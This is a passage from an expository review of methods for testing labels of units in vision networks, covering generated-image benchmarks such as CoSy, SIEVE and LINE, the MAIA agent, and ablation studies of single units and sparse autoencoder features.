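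### Images generated from the label

A text-to-image model can produce pictures for labels that would be awkward to search for, in any quantity. CoSy, the benchmark by Kopf and colleagues, scores a unit's response to such pictures against its response to control photographs in two ways. With a₁, …, aₙ as the n control activations and b₁, …, bₘ as the m activations on generated images, the scores are

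- AUC = (number of pairs with aᵢ < bⱼ) / (n·m);
- mean activation difference = (mean of b − mean of a) / (standard deviation of a).

The AUC is the probability that a random generated image activates the unit more than a random control image. A useless label scores about 0.5, and a label scores 1 if all its generated images activate the unit more than every control image. The mean activation difference also measures how much more the generated images activate the unit on average, in standard deviations of the control activations. If control images average 1 with a standard deviation of 2, and generated bird images average 5, the difference is (5 − 1) / 2 = 2.

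Kopf and colleagues first checked the benchmark on final-layer units, which have known correct labels. Across four networks, correct labels had an average AUC of 0.98 or 0.99, while randomly chosen labels averaged between 0.44 and 0.49. Generated images activated these units slightly more than real photographs of the same category, but the two ranges of activation overlapped heavily. Generated images therefore seem to be acceptable substitutes for photographs of ordinary objects.

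They then scored labels for hidden units in the second-to-last layer of six networks, where the correct labels are unknown. CLIP-Dissect's average AUC was between 0.78 and 0.95, depending on the network. INVERT, which picks the concept whose labelled images a unit best separates from the rest, scored between 0.73 and 0.96. The benchmark probably favours INVERT, since INVERT chooses its labels by AUC. MILAN scored between 0.44 and 0.65, little better than random labels.

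MILAN's result is hard to interpret because it often produces labels such as "white areas" or "nothing", which Kopf and colleagues suspect the image generator couldn't draw. They argue that an explanation should be understandable to people, so trouble with such labels is partly a flaw in the labels. This is a fair point about "nothing" but less convincing for "white areas", which anyone can understand. Poor labels or poor generated images could also explain their finding that labels score worse in earlier layers, where units tend to respond to simpler features.

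An AUC also sets a fairly low bar, because generated images only have to beat ordinary photographs. Ji and colleagues use a stricter measure in their own labelling method, SIEVE. They find the activation T that only the top 1% of probe images exceed, and compute the *activation rate*:

AR = (generated images with activation above T) / (all generated images).

SIEVE works in three steps:

1. *Select.* Keep only units whose 99th-percentile activation is well above their median, by a factor of 10 in the main experiments, and take the top 20 images of each.
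2. *Hypothesise.* Crop each image to the region that activates the unit most, group similar crops together, and use CLIP to find the two best-matching concepts for each group.
3. *Verify.* Generate images of each concept, compute the activation rate, and discard the concepts that score poorly.

Grouping the crops allows a polysemantic unit to receive several labels, and the last step can reject some of them. For example, the strongly activating images for unit 162 in the second-to-last layer of ResNet-18 suggested both "small round beards" and "curly dense coat", and a person looking at them would have had little reason to prefer one label to the other. Images generated from the first label activated the unit above the threshold 26% of the time, compared with 98% for the second.

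Ji and colleagues also used the activation rate to compare labelling tools on ResNet-50, including FALCON and WWW, two other tools that work from strongly activating images. The table shows each tool's average rate for the second-to-last layer, using the higher average for tools run with two word lists.

| Tool | Mean activation rate |
|---|---|
| Network Dissection | 45.0% |
| MILAN | 46.1% |
| FALCON | 46.3% |
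| WWW | 50.2% |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 51.5% |
| CLIP-Dissect | 57.9% |
| SIEVE without its Verify step | 72.9% |
| SIEVE | 86.3% |

Only 1% of probe images exceed the threshold by design, so even 45% is far above chance. Labels from top images therefore carry information about what drives these units. But around half of the images generated to match a label failed to drive the unit strongly, even though a generator asked for a bird will usually put the bird in plain view. The same average could result from half the labels being wrong or from most of them being half right. The gap between unit 162's two labels suggests that at least some were wrong.

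SIEVE's 86% is not comparable with the other figures, because Ji and colleagues discard every SIEVE label whose activation rate is below the average for all SIEVE's labels, then average the rest. This filtering would raise any tool's average. Without it, SIEVE reaches 73%, which is about a quarter better than CLIP-Dissect, whereas the paper claims it is nearly 1.5 times as good. Even 73% may slightly overstate SIEVE's performance, because its Select step skips units with no clear preference.

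Discarding labels still has some merit, because leaving a unit unlabelled does less harm than giving it a wrong label. An auditor would rather have the remaining labels than the full list. The 86% figure describes those remaining labels, and it would be more convincing if it came from a second batch of generated images.

Ji and colleagues also changed units directly. Unit 39 in ResNet-50 responds mainly to cat eyes, according to a heatmap of where in the image it fires. When they ablated it, accuracy fell mostly for cat-like categories, so the unit apparently contributes to recognising cats. The generated images could not have shown this. But the result would look much the same if the right label were "cat faces", and a result from one unit is weak evidence about the others.

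### Using the responses to search for a better label

If a low score shows that a label is wrong, a tool can try another one. *LINE* automates this in a loop. It begins with ten ImageNet category names for each unit, five that activate the unit strongly and five chosen at random. Then it repeats the following steps ten times:

1. A language model reads the list of concepts tried so far, with their scores, and proposes a new one.
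2. An image generator draws five pictures of the new concept, varying the camera angle and the lighting.
3. The network processes the pictures, and the unit's mean activation becomes the concept's score.
4. The concept and its score join the list.

Finally, the language model writes one phrase that covers the three best concepts, and LINE scores that phrase too. The concept with the highest score becomes the label. For about a quarter of the units, the language model had proposed the winning concept, which was not on the starting list.

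For one unit in a ResNet-50 trained to recognise places, the search started with "pool table" at 0.88, "dumbbell" at 0.72 and "barbell" at 0.62. The language model then proposed "flat surface", which scored 0.11, and "weightlifting", which scored 1.46 and became the label. It also wasted steps by repeating "dumbbell" and "barbell". The final label seems much better than "pool table", but it leaves out pool tables, which had the second-highest score of everything tried. The researchers acknowledge that LINE tends to follow the most promising line of search and can miss other concepts that a polysemantic unit responds to. The search can also fail because of where it starts. For a unit that responded to graduation clothes, none of the starting categories were related to graduation, and the loop never found the concept.

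On CoSy, LINE's labels had an average AUC of 0.95, against 0.84 for CLIP-Dissect, 0.82 for INVERT and 0.76 for Describe-and-Dissect. But LINE chose its labels by how strongly images from one image generator activated the unit, and the CoSy test used the same generator. When the researchers gave LINE a different generator and kept the test the same, its AUC fell to 0.93. The shared generator therefore helped a little but doesn't explain most of the lead.

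A second test used real photographs from the validation set instead of generated images. SigLIP, an image–text model, scored how well each photograph matched the label, and the researchers correlated these scores with the unit's activations. LINE again came first, with an overall correlation of 0.047 (printed as 0.47 in the table, which uses units of 10⁻¹). Describe-and-Dissect, which came last on AUC, was second with 0.041, and CLIP-Dissect and INVERT both reached 0.024.

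These tiny correlations don't prove that the labels are bad. Hardly any photographs show weightlifting, and on the rest the unit's activation varies for reasons the label was never meant to cover. SigLIP's ratings also add noise. A good narrow label might therefore correlate only weakly with the activations. But the researchers conclude that LINE's labels match the full range of a unit's activations, not just the top, and a correlation of 0.047 gives very little support for that. A unit's AUC also only weakly predicted its correlation. A label can evidently name something that strongly activates a unit and still be almost no help in predicting its response to a typical photograph.

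### Removing the named object

A generated picture of a bird differs from a control photograph in nearly everything, including background and style. Removing the bird from a photograph gives a cleaner test of whether the bird causes the activation.

*LINE* ran its removal test, which uses an image-editing model, on photographs that strongly activated units in the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50. Removing a volcano reduced one unit's activation to nearly zero, and removing a steam train did the same for another. Altering or removing a barometer lowered the activation of a third. This is direct evidence that the objects, or something the edits removed along with them, were activating those units in those photographs.

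Appendix D.2 describes problems with other edits. The editing model sometimes left the object in place, and sometimes changed parts of the scene it should have left alone. For one unit, most of the removals worked, but the activation rose in one of six photographs. The edited image also sometimes had a different resolution from the original, and when the researchers edited more images, they found that this difference alone could lower activations. They conclude that someone still has to inspect the edits by hand.

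The resolution problem is the most worrying of these because it can make a wrong label look right. If the editing model fails to remove an object, the activation stays high and a correct label may look wrong, but a person can see the mistake. If the edit leaves an artefact that lowers the activation, the result looks exactly like a successful test. One remedy would be a control edit, in which the same model removes another object of similar size from the same photograph. The label would gain support only if removing the named object lowered the activation clearly more than removing the other object did.

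### An agent that designs the experiments

LINE's search uses only generated images, and its removal test comes afterwards. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) describes MAIA, a system that can combine all these methods. In MAIA, a vision-language model writes short programs that call a set of tools. It can fetch the 15 images that activate a unit most, generate new images, edit existing ones, and ask a fresh copy of the model, which has no access to the earlier experiments, to describe what it sees. MAIA typically starts from the top images, forms a hypothesis, designs images to distinguish it from the alternatives, measures the activations and revises the hypothesis. For example, it can generate a bow tie on a pet and another on a child to test whether a unit responds to bow ties or to who is wearing them. It can also edit antelope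 horns onto a horse, a combination that no probe dataset is likely to contain.

The researchers had MAIA label 100 units in each of three networks and had human experts label a quarter of them using the same tools. To compare the labels, they asked a language model to write image prompts from each one, some that should activate the unit and some that should not. A second copy of the model matched every label to the prompts that fitted it best and worst, and an image generator made images from those prompts. MAIA's labels predicted the activations better than MILAN's in all three networks, and often about as well as the experts' labels. The comparison can miss errors that all the labels share, because the prompts come from the labels. If MAIA, MILAN and the experts all labeled a unit "bird" when it responds to bird feeders, the test might not include a picture of an empty feeder to reveal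 the mistake.

A second evaluation avoids this by using units whose correct labels are known. The researchers built 85 *synthetic neurons* from an object detector, each designed to respond to a concept they specified. Some respond to one thing, such as stripes, some to either of two unrelated things, such as trains or instruments, and some to one thing only when another is present, such as a dog with a leash. The last group resembles a unit that responds only when a bird and a feeder appear together, which is hard to label correctly from top images alone.

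Human judges saw the true label next to two descriptions and picked the better match. They preferred MAIA's description to MILAN's in 73% of comparisons and to the human experts' in 53%. They preferred the experts' to MILAN's in 83%. The results are impressive for an automatic tool, but a description can win just by being less wrong, so the percentages don't measure how often MAIA found the exact concept. Synthetic neurons are also simpler than real ones, because the detector can only recognise fairly simple concepts.

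MAIA did worse when it had only top-activating images, or only images it generated, than when it had both. This is some evidence that experiments add useful information to the top images that other tools use for labeling. It also suggests that top images are a good starting point.

The researchers also tried MAIA on a problem much like that of an auditor with a wildlife classifier. They trained ResNet-18 to recognise four dog breeds, each shown mostly with one kind of background, and then tested it on images that paired the breeds with different backgrounds. The network was right 73.1% of the time. The researchers then picked out the 50 most informative units in its last layer. MAIA ran experiments on each and chose 22 that it judged to respond to a breed whatever the background. A simple classifier trained on just these units, with the same biased data, was right 83.7% of the time. When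 a standard statistical method chose 22 units using the biased data, accuracy was only 75.7%, and a random choice of 22 did worse than the original network. With balanced data, the statistical method reached 86.5%, so MAIA achieved most of that improvement without using any balanced data. This result is better evidence for MAIA's judgements than a judge's preference between two phrases, but like MILAN's success with misleading text, it supports the chosen units as a group and not each description.

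Rott Shaham and colleagues report that MAIA's image tools did not always generate or edit images as requested. Results improved when they substituted a better generator, so poor tools were limiting the agent. MAIA was also prone to confirmation bias and sometimes drew conclusions from very few images. The researchers think that it still needs human supervision. OpenMAIA, a 2025 version, replaces the proprietary model with open-source ones. *LINE* objects that such agents are complicated and hard to inspect, whereas its own loop leaves a complete list of concepts, pictures and scores. This list makes the process easier to check, but the loop allows a much narrower range of experiments.

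### Enough to make the unit fire, or needed for it?

Generating images from a label tests whether the labelled thing is *sufficient* to make the unit fire, but not whether it is *necessary*. If a tool labels a unit "goldfinch" when the unit responds to all animals, generated goldfinches will still activate it, almost always more strongly than random photographs of furniture, food and vehicles. CoSy would give the label a high AUC, and SIEVE could give it a high activation rate. LINE suggests that CoSy may favour more specific labels for a similar reason.

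Even sufficiency is hard to establish with generated images. An image generated from the prompt "goldfinch" will probably include a branch and some leaves, and LINE's prompts vary the angle and the lighting but not the setting. A high score then shows that goldfinches in their usual surroundings are sufficient to activate the neuron, which may be responding to the surroundings. Experimenters can address this by prompting for a goldfinch on a kitchen table, provided that they think to do so and the generator produces one. Another option is to paste a small patch showing the object into an unrelated photograph.

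Removal tests necessity only within one photograph, so it can't reveal what else a polysemantic unit responds to. It also can't show that the goldfinch label is much too narrow. Taking the goldfinch out of the photograph leaves no animal in it, so the activation falls, just as it would for a unit that responded only to goldfinches. The label has then passed tests of both sufficiency and necessity.

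Swapping the goldfinch for a sparrow or a dog would catch the mistake, because the activation would stay high. Rott Shaham and colleagues prompted MAIA to use replacements, such as a plain shirt in place of a bow tie, because their editing tool was bad at removing things. Replacing an object also lets the experimenter, rather than the editing model, decide what fills the gap.

All these tests depend on a generator or editor that can depict the subject accurately. Ji and colleagues tried SIEVE on a ResNet-18 trained on satellite images, and the generated pictures differed obviously from real aerial views in perspective and texture. Mean activation rates were lower than for a ResNet-18 trained on ordinary photographs of places, at 43% instead of 57% for CLIP-Dissect, 37% instead of 47% for WWW, and 75% instead of 84% for SIEVE. The researchers point out that verification still helped, since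 SIEVE kept its lead. But SIEVE's figure again leaves out the labels it had discarded, and some of those may have been correct here, with the generator drawing what they described badly. For satellite or medical images, real images of the labelled thing may be the better test, where they are available.

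## The case for testing labels by switching the neuron off

Editing an image can show that a goldfinch makes a unit fire, but the firing might still have no effect on the rest of the network. On the third view, anyone who uses a label to explain the network's behaviour must be able to predict what changes when the unit changes. If a unit labelled "bed" helps a network recognise places, switching it off should make the network worse at recognising bedrooms but not beaches. If the network still recognises bedrooms just as well, the label may still be right about what makes the unit fire, but it has no support as an explanation of how the network recognises bedrooms.

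Researchers first disagreed about whether units with clear preferences matter to a network at all.

### Selective units that seemed not to matter

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether units that strongly prefer one class matter more than units that don't. They measured preference with a selectivity index:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

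Here μ_max is the unit's mean activation on the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its mean activation on all other classes. A unit that averaged 6 on birds and 2 on everything else would score (6 − 2)/(6 + 2) = 0.5. A score of 0 means the unit responds equally to all classes, and a score of 1 means it responds to only one.

The researchers zeroed units one at a time in three kinds of network, including a small one for handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. They then compared each unit's selectivity with the resulting increase in the network's overall error. If selective units contributed most to performance, the two should rise together. For digits, the rank correlation was only 0.095, and zeroing a highly selective unit often had almost no effect. For CIFAR-10, it was −0.428, so removing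 selective units tended to do less damage. On ImageNet, removing highly selective channels did no more damage than removing unselective ones.

In these networks, selectivity rises with depth and the damage from ablation falls, so pooling the layers would produce a negative correlation even if the two were unrelated within each layer. When Morcos and colleagues analysed the layers separately, the early ones accounted for most of the negative relationship and the later ones showed no relationship. Units that respond to whole objects are mostly in later layers, so the relevant finding for object labels is that selectivity didn't predict importance in those layers.

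Even that poses a difficulty for labelling. The researchers concluded that searching for a unit's ideal input may be a misleading way to understand a network. They added that they had measured selectivity for classes rather than features such as fur or wheels, so the result may not extend to units that respond to parts or textures. The result also doesn't count against a claim about what makes a unit fire, because a unit that responds only to sevens still does so even if the network works without it.

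Zero may also be an unnatural value for a neuron, in which case the value itself would cause some of the damage. The usual remedy is mean ablation, which sets the neuron to its average activation instead. But when Morcos and colleagues ablated growing numbers of channels in CIFAR-10 networks, setting them to their means did significantly more damage than setting them to zero. This is likely because these networks turn every negative activation into zero, so the later layers regularly receive zeros, whereas a mean can be a value the unit never takes. For example, a unit that is at 0 on half the images and at 10 on the other half is never at its mean of 5. The better value therefore depends on the network, and an ablation result is more convincing if it holds with both zero and the mean.

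### Losses on particular classes

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, ran much the same experiment but also recorded how much accuracy fell on each class. They trained separate versions of ResNet-18 and AlexNet, an older convolutional network, on ImageNet and on Places, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. The top images of one unit in the Places version of AlexNet show beds. Switching it off lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Switching off a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points.

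Overall accuracy hides such losses because it averages over all classes. If every class has the same number of test images, then

overall loss = (sum of the losses on each class) / (number of classes).

A 50-point loss on one of 365 classes, with no change elsewhere, lowers overall accuracy by 50/365, or about 0.14 points. For the bed unit, youth hostels and bedrooms together contribute (23 + 15)/365, or about 0.10 points, around half of the total loss.

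This explains much of the disagreement. Zhou and colleagues confirmed that removing a more selective unit tends to reduce overall accuracy less, but found that it also tends to reduce accuracy more on the worst-affected class. A unit can be vital for recognizing two or three scenes and still barely affect the average. Someone who wants to shrink a network can reasonably look at overall accuracy, but a label such as "bed" implies a prediction about particular classes, so it should be tested by the loss of accuracy on those classes.

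The choice of outcome probably doesn't explain the whole difference. CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, so a 30-point loss on one of them would lower overall accuracy by a noticeable 3 points. Training methods may account for some of the rest. Morcos and colleagues normally trained their convolutional networks with batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, and found that it makes channels less selective. Zhou and colleagues found that adding batch normalisation to AlexNet reduced how much accuracy the worst-hit class lost when one unit was removed. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, reduced that loss much further.

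One of the 365 classes will always fare worst after a deletion, even if the deleted unit has no particular role. Zhou and colleagues therefore also deleted random directions, each a mixture of all the units in a layer. Deleting these directions harmed the worst-hit class less than deleting single units did. For more than half the units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, removing just that unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points.

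They also tested whether a unit's match with named concepts predicts which class loses the most accuracy when the unit is switched off. They trained five copies of AlexNet from different starting points and scored each unit against the 1,198 concepts of Network Dissection. They then trained a simple classifier on three of the copies to predict the most affected class from these scores. On the other two copies it was right for 38.7% of units, compared with about 0.3% for a random guess among 365 classes. This is good evidence that concept scores carry information about a unit's effect, but the classifier used the scores for every concept, while a label keeps only the best one. Predicting from how the unit's activation varied between scene classes worked almost as well, at 38.1% to 38.3%, so the concept scores added little to that information.

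### When other units can compensate

Suppose two units respond to beds and the later layers need only one of them. Removing either one alone changes nothing, but removing both makes the network miss bedrooms. An experimenter who tested units one at a time would conclude that neither matters. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) reports this kind of redundancy, with some features present in several units. It also describes units that mattered to most classes, some that mattered only to particular classes, and some that didn't matter at all.

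Removing units in groups shows their effect better than removing them one at a time. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes a study in which Amjad and colleagues removed single units and got the same result as Morcos and colleagues. When they removed many units together, selectivity appeared mildly beneficial. Zhou and colleagues built up groups by repeatedly adding the unit whose removal would most reduce accuracy on a chosen class. Removing five units from AlexNet's last convolutional layer lowered accuracy on the class by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing random groups made a negligible difference.

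Ablation has another limitation, even when applied to groups. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) points out that it shows how a trained network performs without units it learned to use, but not whether the network needed to learn selective units at all. The paper studies that question by penalising selectivity during training. The limitation matters less when labelling an existing network, because a label describes the units the network has, not the ones it might have learned.

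### From labels to objects that disappear

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, combined labels with group ablation. They used an updated version of Network Dissection to label the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 network trained on Places. Using the training images, they zeroed each unit in turn and ranked the units by how much accuracy on a given class fell. They then used separate images to measure the effect of removing groups of units.

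The four most important units for "ski resort" had labels for snow, mountains, houses and trees. The table shows the effect of removing larger numbers of units. Ski-resort accuracy here averages the share of ski resorts that the network recognises and the share of other scenes it correctly rejects, so guessing gives 50%.

| Units removed | Ski-resort accuracy | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
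| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | not reported |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

If the network wrongly calls almost no other scene a ski resort, these figures mean that it recognised about 63% of ski resorts with all units on, 28% without the four units and 7% without the 20. The remaining 492 units could not make up for the loss. Other classes behaved similarly, and removing the 20 most important units for a class lowered accuracy on that class to 53.0% on average. Redundancy therefore has limits, at least when the experimenter removes the right 20 units.

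Bau and colleagues' results are strong evidence that the network relies on a few units to recognize each class. They are weaker evidence for the labels, because the researchers chose units by how much switching them off reduced accuracy and looked at the labels afterwards. Snow is a convincing explanation for ski resorts, but trees and houses would fit a village or a park just as well. A stricter test would choose units by label and predict the drop in accuracy before measuring it.

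The same paper does this with a *generative adversarial network* (GAN), whose generator turns random numbers into a picture. The generator's units act before the picture exists, so they can't be responding to anything in it. A label such as "tree" can only mean that the unit's activity goes with trees in the output, or that the unit produces them. The researchers took a generator trained on photographs of churches and chose the 20 units in one layer whose activation maps best matched the trees in its pictures. Removing these units reduced tree pixels by 53.3% over 10,000 pictures. Buildings stayed in place, and the generator filled in walls and windows where trees had hidden them. The labels therefore correctly predicted that the removal would affect trees and not buildings. Almost half of the tree pixels survived, so other units must also contribute to trees.

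Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*, had introduced this experiment with a measure that combines switching units off with forcing them on. For a set of units U and an object c,

average causal effect = (share of pixels showing c with U forced on) − (share showing c with U at zero).

The paper also divides both shares by how common the object normally is, so that rare and common objects can be compared. Forcing units on can reveal conditions that a label leaves out. When the researchers turned on 20 door units at one place in a church scene, doors appeared on buildings, in a style that suited each building, but not in the sky or on trees. "Door" is therefore a fair description of what these units can produce, but the result depends on the rest of the scene.

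The effect of switching units off depended on the scene too. In generated conference rooms, switching off 20 units chosen for their causal effect on an object erased most of the people, curtains or windows, but only made tables and chairs smaller or sparser. In bedrooms, however, windows were hard to remove. The researchers suspect that the generator has learned to treat some objects as essential to a scene. If so, failing to remove chairs wouldn't show that the label "chair" was wrong.

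The same paper has one of the best results for labelling from top images. In about ten minutes, someone looked at the ten pictures that most activated each of 512 units and picked out 20 units whose pictures had obvious flaws. Zeroing these units reduced a standard measure of the distance between generated and real images from 43.16 to 27.14, while zeroing 20 random units left it at 43.17. People preferred the repaired pictures to the originals 72.4% of the time. A judgement based only on top images therefore correctly predicted the effect of ablation. But "produces flaws" is a much coarser label than "door", and the researchers measured the improvement on pictures that strongly activated these units, where the effect should be largest.

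### A large test of written labels, in a language model

Huang and colleagues tested the causal claims behind a large set of written labels, which none of these experiments did, but they studied a language model. GPT-4 had written the labels for neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older model. To give the labels the best chance, they sampled 300 neurons from the roughly 1,700 whose labels had scored at least 0.8 for predicting activations. Those 1,700 were about the top 0.6% of all the neurons labelled.

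They first checked when the neurons fired. On average, a neuron fired on 64% of the inputs its label described, and only half of the inputs that made it fire matched the label. The high scores did not reflect this because each was based on only ten texts, the five that activated the neuron most and five random ones. If a neuron responds to "2000" but its label is "the years 2000 and 2001", ten such texts will almost never include the "2001" that would expose the mistake.

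Huang and colleagues then tested whether the model used the neurons as the labels implied. For a neuron labelled "years", an experimenter might give the model the prompt "The year after 2023 is" and replace the neuron's activation with one recorded when the prompt named a different year. If the neuron carries the year, the answer should change to match the other prompt. Using a recorded activation also avoids having to choose an artificial value such as zero. They found no evidence that the neurons carried the concepts in their labels, and concluded that even the most confident labels have "little to no causal efficacy".

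A label passes this test only if its neuron alone controls the answer. If a dozen neurons shared the information, all 12 labels would fail, even if they were correct. The result still matters to an engineer who wants to edit the model by changing the neuron a label points to.

We can't assume that vision labels fail at the same rate. Zhou and colleagues ran a partly comparable test in vision and found a clear but limited connection between concepts and effects. But they used concept scores rather than written labels, and they predicted which scene class would suffer most rather than testing whether the network used the named concept. A proper equivalent would take several hundred written labels for vision units, find a task that depends on each named thing, and swap the unit's activation between images with and without it.

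### Strong activation that lowers the score

Labelling tools that use top images assume that a unit's strongest activations are the ones worth explaining. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, give a reason to doubt this if the aim is to explain the output. Their method, CODEC, replaces a unit's activation with its *contribution*, an estimate of how much the activation raises or lowers a chosen output. The simplest version is

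contribution = activation × (change in the output per unit of activation).

Suppose one neuron has an activation of 5, and each point of activation lowers the score for "goldfinch" by 0.4, so the neuron contributes −2. Another neuron has an activation of only 1 but raises the score by 3. Ranking by activation puts the first neuron on top, even though the second better explains why the network answered "goldfinch".

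In practice, Melander and colleagues used *integrated gradients*, which adds up the effect in small steps from a baseline to the actual value. The contributions then sum to the output being explained, here the score of the network's top-ranked class. The method needs a baseline, so it only partly avoids the problem of choosing a reference value.

They calculated contributions in ResNet-50 for all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Fewer channels had large contributions than had large activations, and a highly active channel could lower the score of the winning class. In early layers, the same channel tended to raise the score at some positions in the image and lower it at others by similar amounts. In later layers, these effects became increasingly independent, and a channel tended to mainly raise the score or mainly lower it. A late channel can therefore be highly active on an image and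 mostly lower the winning class's score.

For such a unit, a label from top images could correctly describe what makes it fire and still suggest the wrong role. A unit that responds to snow might reduce the score for "beach". Someone who saw it fire on a photograph of a snowy beach might conclude that snow had helped the network answer "beach", when the unit had actually lowered that score. Ablation would reveal the mistake, as long as the experimenter looked for gains as well as losses. Zhou and colleagues noticed small gains on some classes when they removed a unit, but saw no meaningful pattern in them.

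Melander and colleagues also compared contributions and activations as guides to ablation. They trained one SAE on each to find groups of channels that work together, and chose the group that best matched each ImageNet class. For "black widow", removing about 2% of the channels greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left the others largely unaffected. Across classes, destroying the network's ability to recognise a class took fewer removals with groups based on contributions than with groups based on activations. The contribution groups also preserved that ability better when the researchers removed all the other channels.

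Contributions predict the effect of ablation, which is not very surprising because their calculation already uses the unit's effect on the output. If a label is meant to explain the output, it therefore makes more sense to describe the images on which a unit contributes most than those on which it is most active.

### Blurring the part or removing the feature

In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) changed both the image and the internal feature. He trained a network that recognised 70 families of aircraft with 92.2% accuracy, then trained an SAE on its last group of layers. He used the top-activating patches to pick eight features with recognisable themes, such as landing gear, cabin windows and the struts between a biplane's wings. None matched its theme perfectly, and one landing-gear feature also responded to areas around the engine.

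For each feature, he took the 50 patches that activated it most and blurred either the patch or a three-by-three block around it. Separately, he set the feature to zero, either at that position or across the whole image. As controls, he blurred a random region of the same image and set a random SAE feature to zero. The table shows the average fall in the network's raw score, or *logit*, for the correct aircraft.

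| Change | Fall in correct logit | Fall with control | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur one patch | 0.478 | 0.080 | 1.5% |
| Blur three-by-three block | 4.503 | 1.074 | 22.0% |
| Zero the feature at one position | 0.007 | 0.000 | 0% |
| Zero the feature everywhere | 0.098 | 0.000 | 0% |

Blurring the larger region reduced the score about 46 times as much as removing the feature everywhere. Sharma had used the labels to find parts of the aircraft that affect the score, but the features accounted for very little of that effect. An auditor who only blurred the image might easily credit a single feature with all the evidence in that region.

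Blurring a block is a larger change than suppressing a feature, though. Blurring removes whatever any feature could detect there, including the shape of the fuselage and the airline's markings, while suppression removes only one of 8,192 features. Sharma suggests that the evidence is spread over several features and positions, so zeroing one feature may underestimate the importance of the broader concept. The network's design supports this explanation, because after the layer he edited, it does little more than average the positions and calculate the class scores. With hardly any later layers to compensate for the missing feature, the other features were probably supplying most of the score already.

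The effect of removing a feature everywhere was small but probably real, since it appeared for all eight features. The comparison with random features makes the effect look more impressive than it is, because most SAE features are inactive on any given patch, and zeroing an inactive feature changes nothing. Random features chosen from those active on the same image would have been a fairer control. Eight hand-picked features from one network are also too few to say how SAE features behave in general.

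Blurring the target block reduced the feature's activation much more than blurring a random block, which supports the description of which part of the image activates the feature. The null result on predictions counts only against the claim that the feature determines the model's answer, not against "landing gear" as a description of what activates it.

A large effect would not have proved the label either. Removing the bed unit harms recognition of bedrooms and youth hostels, but removing a unit for pillows or headboards might do the same. The same ambiguity remained when SIEVE removed its cat-eyes unit.

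### Removing the matching feature in another SAE

A neuron is part of the network being studied, but a sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature depends on how a second network was trained. Two SAEs trained on the same layer from different random starting points learn different features. If one researcher finds that removing a feature changes the output in some way, another researcher's SAE may not contain a feature with the same effect.

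Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this on DINOv2 and SigLIP, whose output is a set of numbers describing the image rather than a class. He trained five SAEs in each of three settings, sampled 128 features from each, and paired every sampled feature with the one in each other SAE that best matched its direction, using each feature only once. He then removed a feature, separately removed its match, and compared the two changes in the output:

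output error = (squared difference between the two changes) / (squared size of the original change).

Both quantities are totals over a set of images. A pair passes if the error is at most 0.25. If the second removal changes the output in the same direction but by only half as much, the error is (1 − 0.5)² = 0.25, and the pair just passes.

| Setting | Matched pairs that pass | Features that pass with all four other SAEs |
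|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 304 of 2,560 (12%) | 50 of 640 (8%) |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 1,057 of 2,560 (41%) | 211 of 640 (33%) |
| DINOv2, layer 11, half as many features | 1,790 of 2,560 (70%) | 368 of 640 (58%) |

The controls rule out that any two removals would look alike. No pair passed when the second SAE had random directions or when Li shuffled the matches among the sampled features. Some effects therefore recur across SAEs, but the share varies greatly with the setting. It also depends somewhat on the 0.25 limit. In the DINOv2 layer 6 setting, a stricter limit of 0.1 gives 7.5% and a looser one of 0.5 gives 16.3%.

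In that setting, 208 of the 512 pairs with closely matching directions still failed. Two features can point the same way but be active on different parts of an image, so removing them changes different things. Comparing what the two features add at the edited layer predicted the result much better, with mistakes on only 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. Li added this comparison after seeing the main results, but it also did well on new images and on a new sample of features. One pair was an exception on three separate sets of images. Its features added nearly the same thing at the edited layer, but removing them had clearly different effects on the output.

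A successful ablation of an SAE feature in one SAE is therefore not enough to show that the result supporting its label is a stable fact about the underlying vision model. Repeating the test in a few other SAEs would help, though failing to find a matching feature wouldn't make the original result false for the first SAE. Li also wanted to know whether features that passed would keep the same names in the other SAE, but the available object annotations named too few of the features to tell.

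## How much of a neuron's effect lies in its strongest activations

A tool that labels a unit from its top images looks at perhaps 15 or 100 images out of 50,000. That would be enough if those images accounted for nearly all of the unit's effect on the network's output. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng measured the share that top images account for. It was so small that they think a label should describe the unit's whole activation range.

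### The effect on each image

They zeroed ResNet-50's channels one at a time and compared the network's answers on ImageNet's validation images with and without each channel. For every image they calculated an *impact*, which combines the changes in accuracy and loss. The loss is a penalty that is zero when the network gives the correct class a probability of 1 and grows as that probability falls.

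impact = (ΔAcc − ΔL) / 2

- ΔAcc is 1 if the network gets the image right only with the unit, −1 if it gets it right only without the unit, and 0 otherwise, divided by the number of images the intact network gets right.
- ΔL is the loss with the unit minus the loss without it, divided by the intact network's total loss over all images.

A positive impact means that the unit helps. In an invented example, the intact network gets 40,000 images right and has a total loss of 50,000. On one image, removing the unit turns a right answer into a wrong one and raises the loss from 0.5 to 1.5. The impact is (1/40,000 + 1/50,000)/2, or 0.0000225. On another image, the answer stays the same and the loss rises from 0.50 to 0.51, which gives an impact of 0.0000001. It takes 225 images like the second to equal the impact of the first, but a dataset may contain thousands of them.

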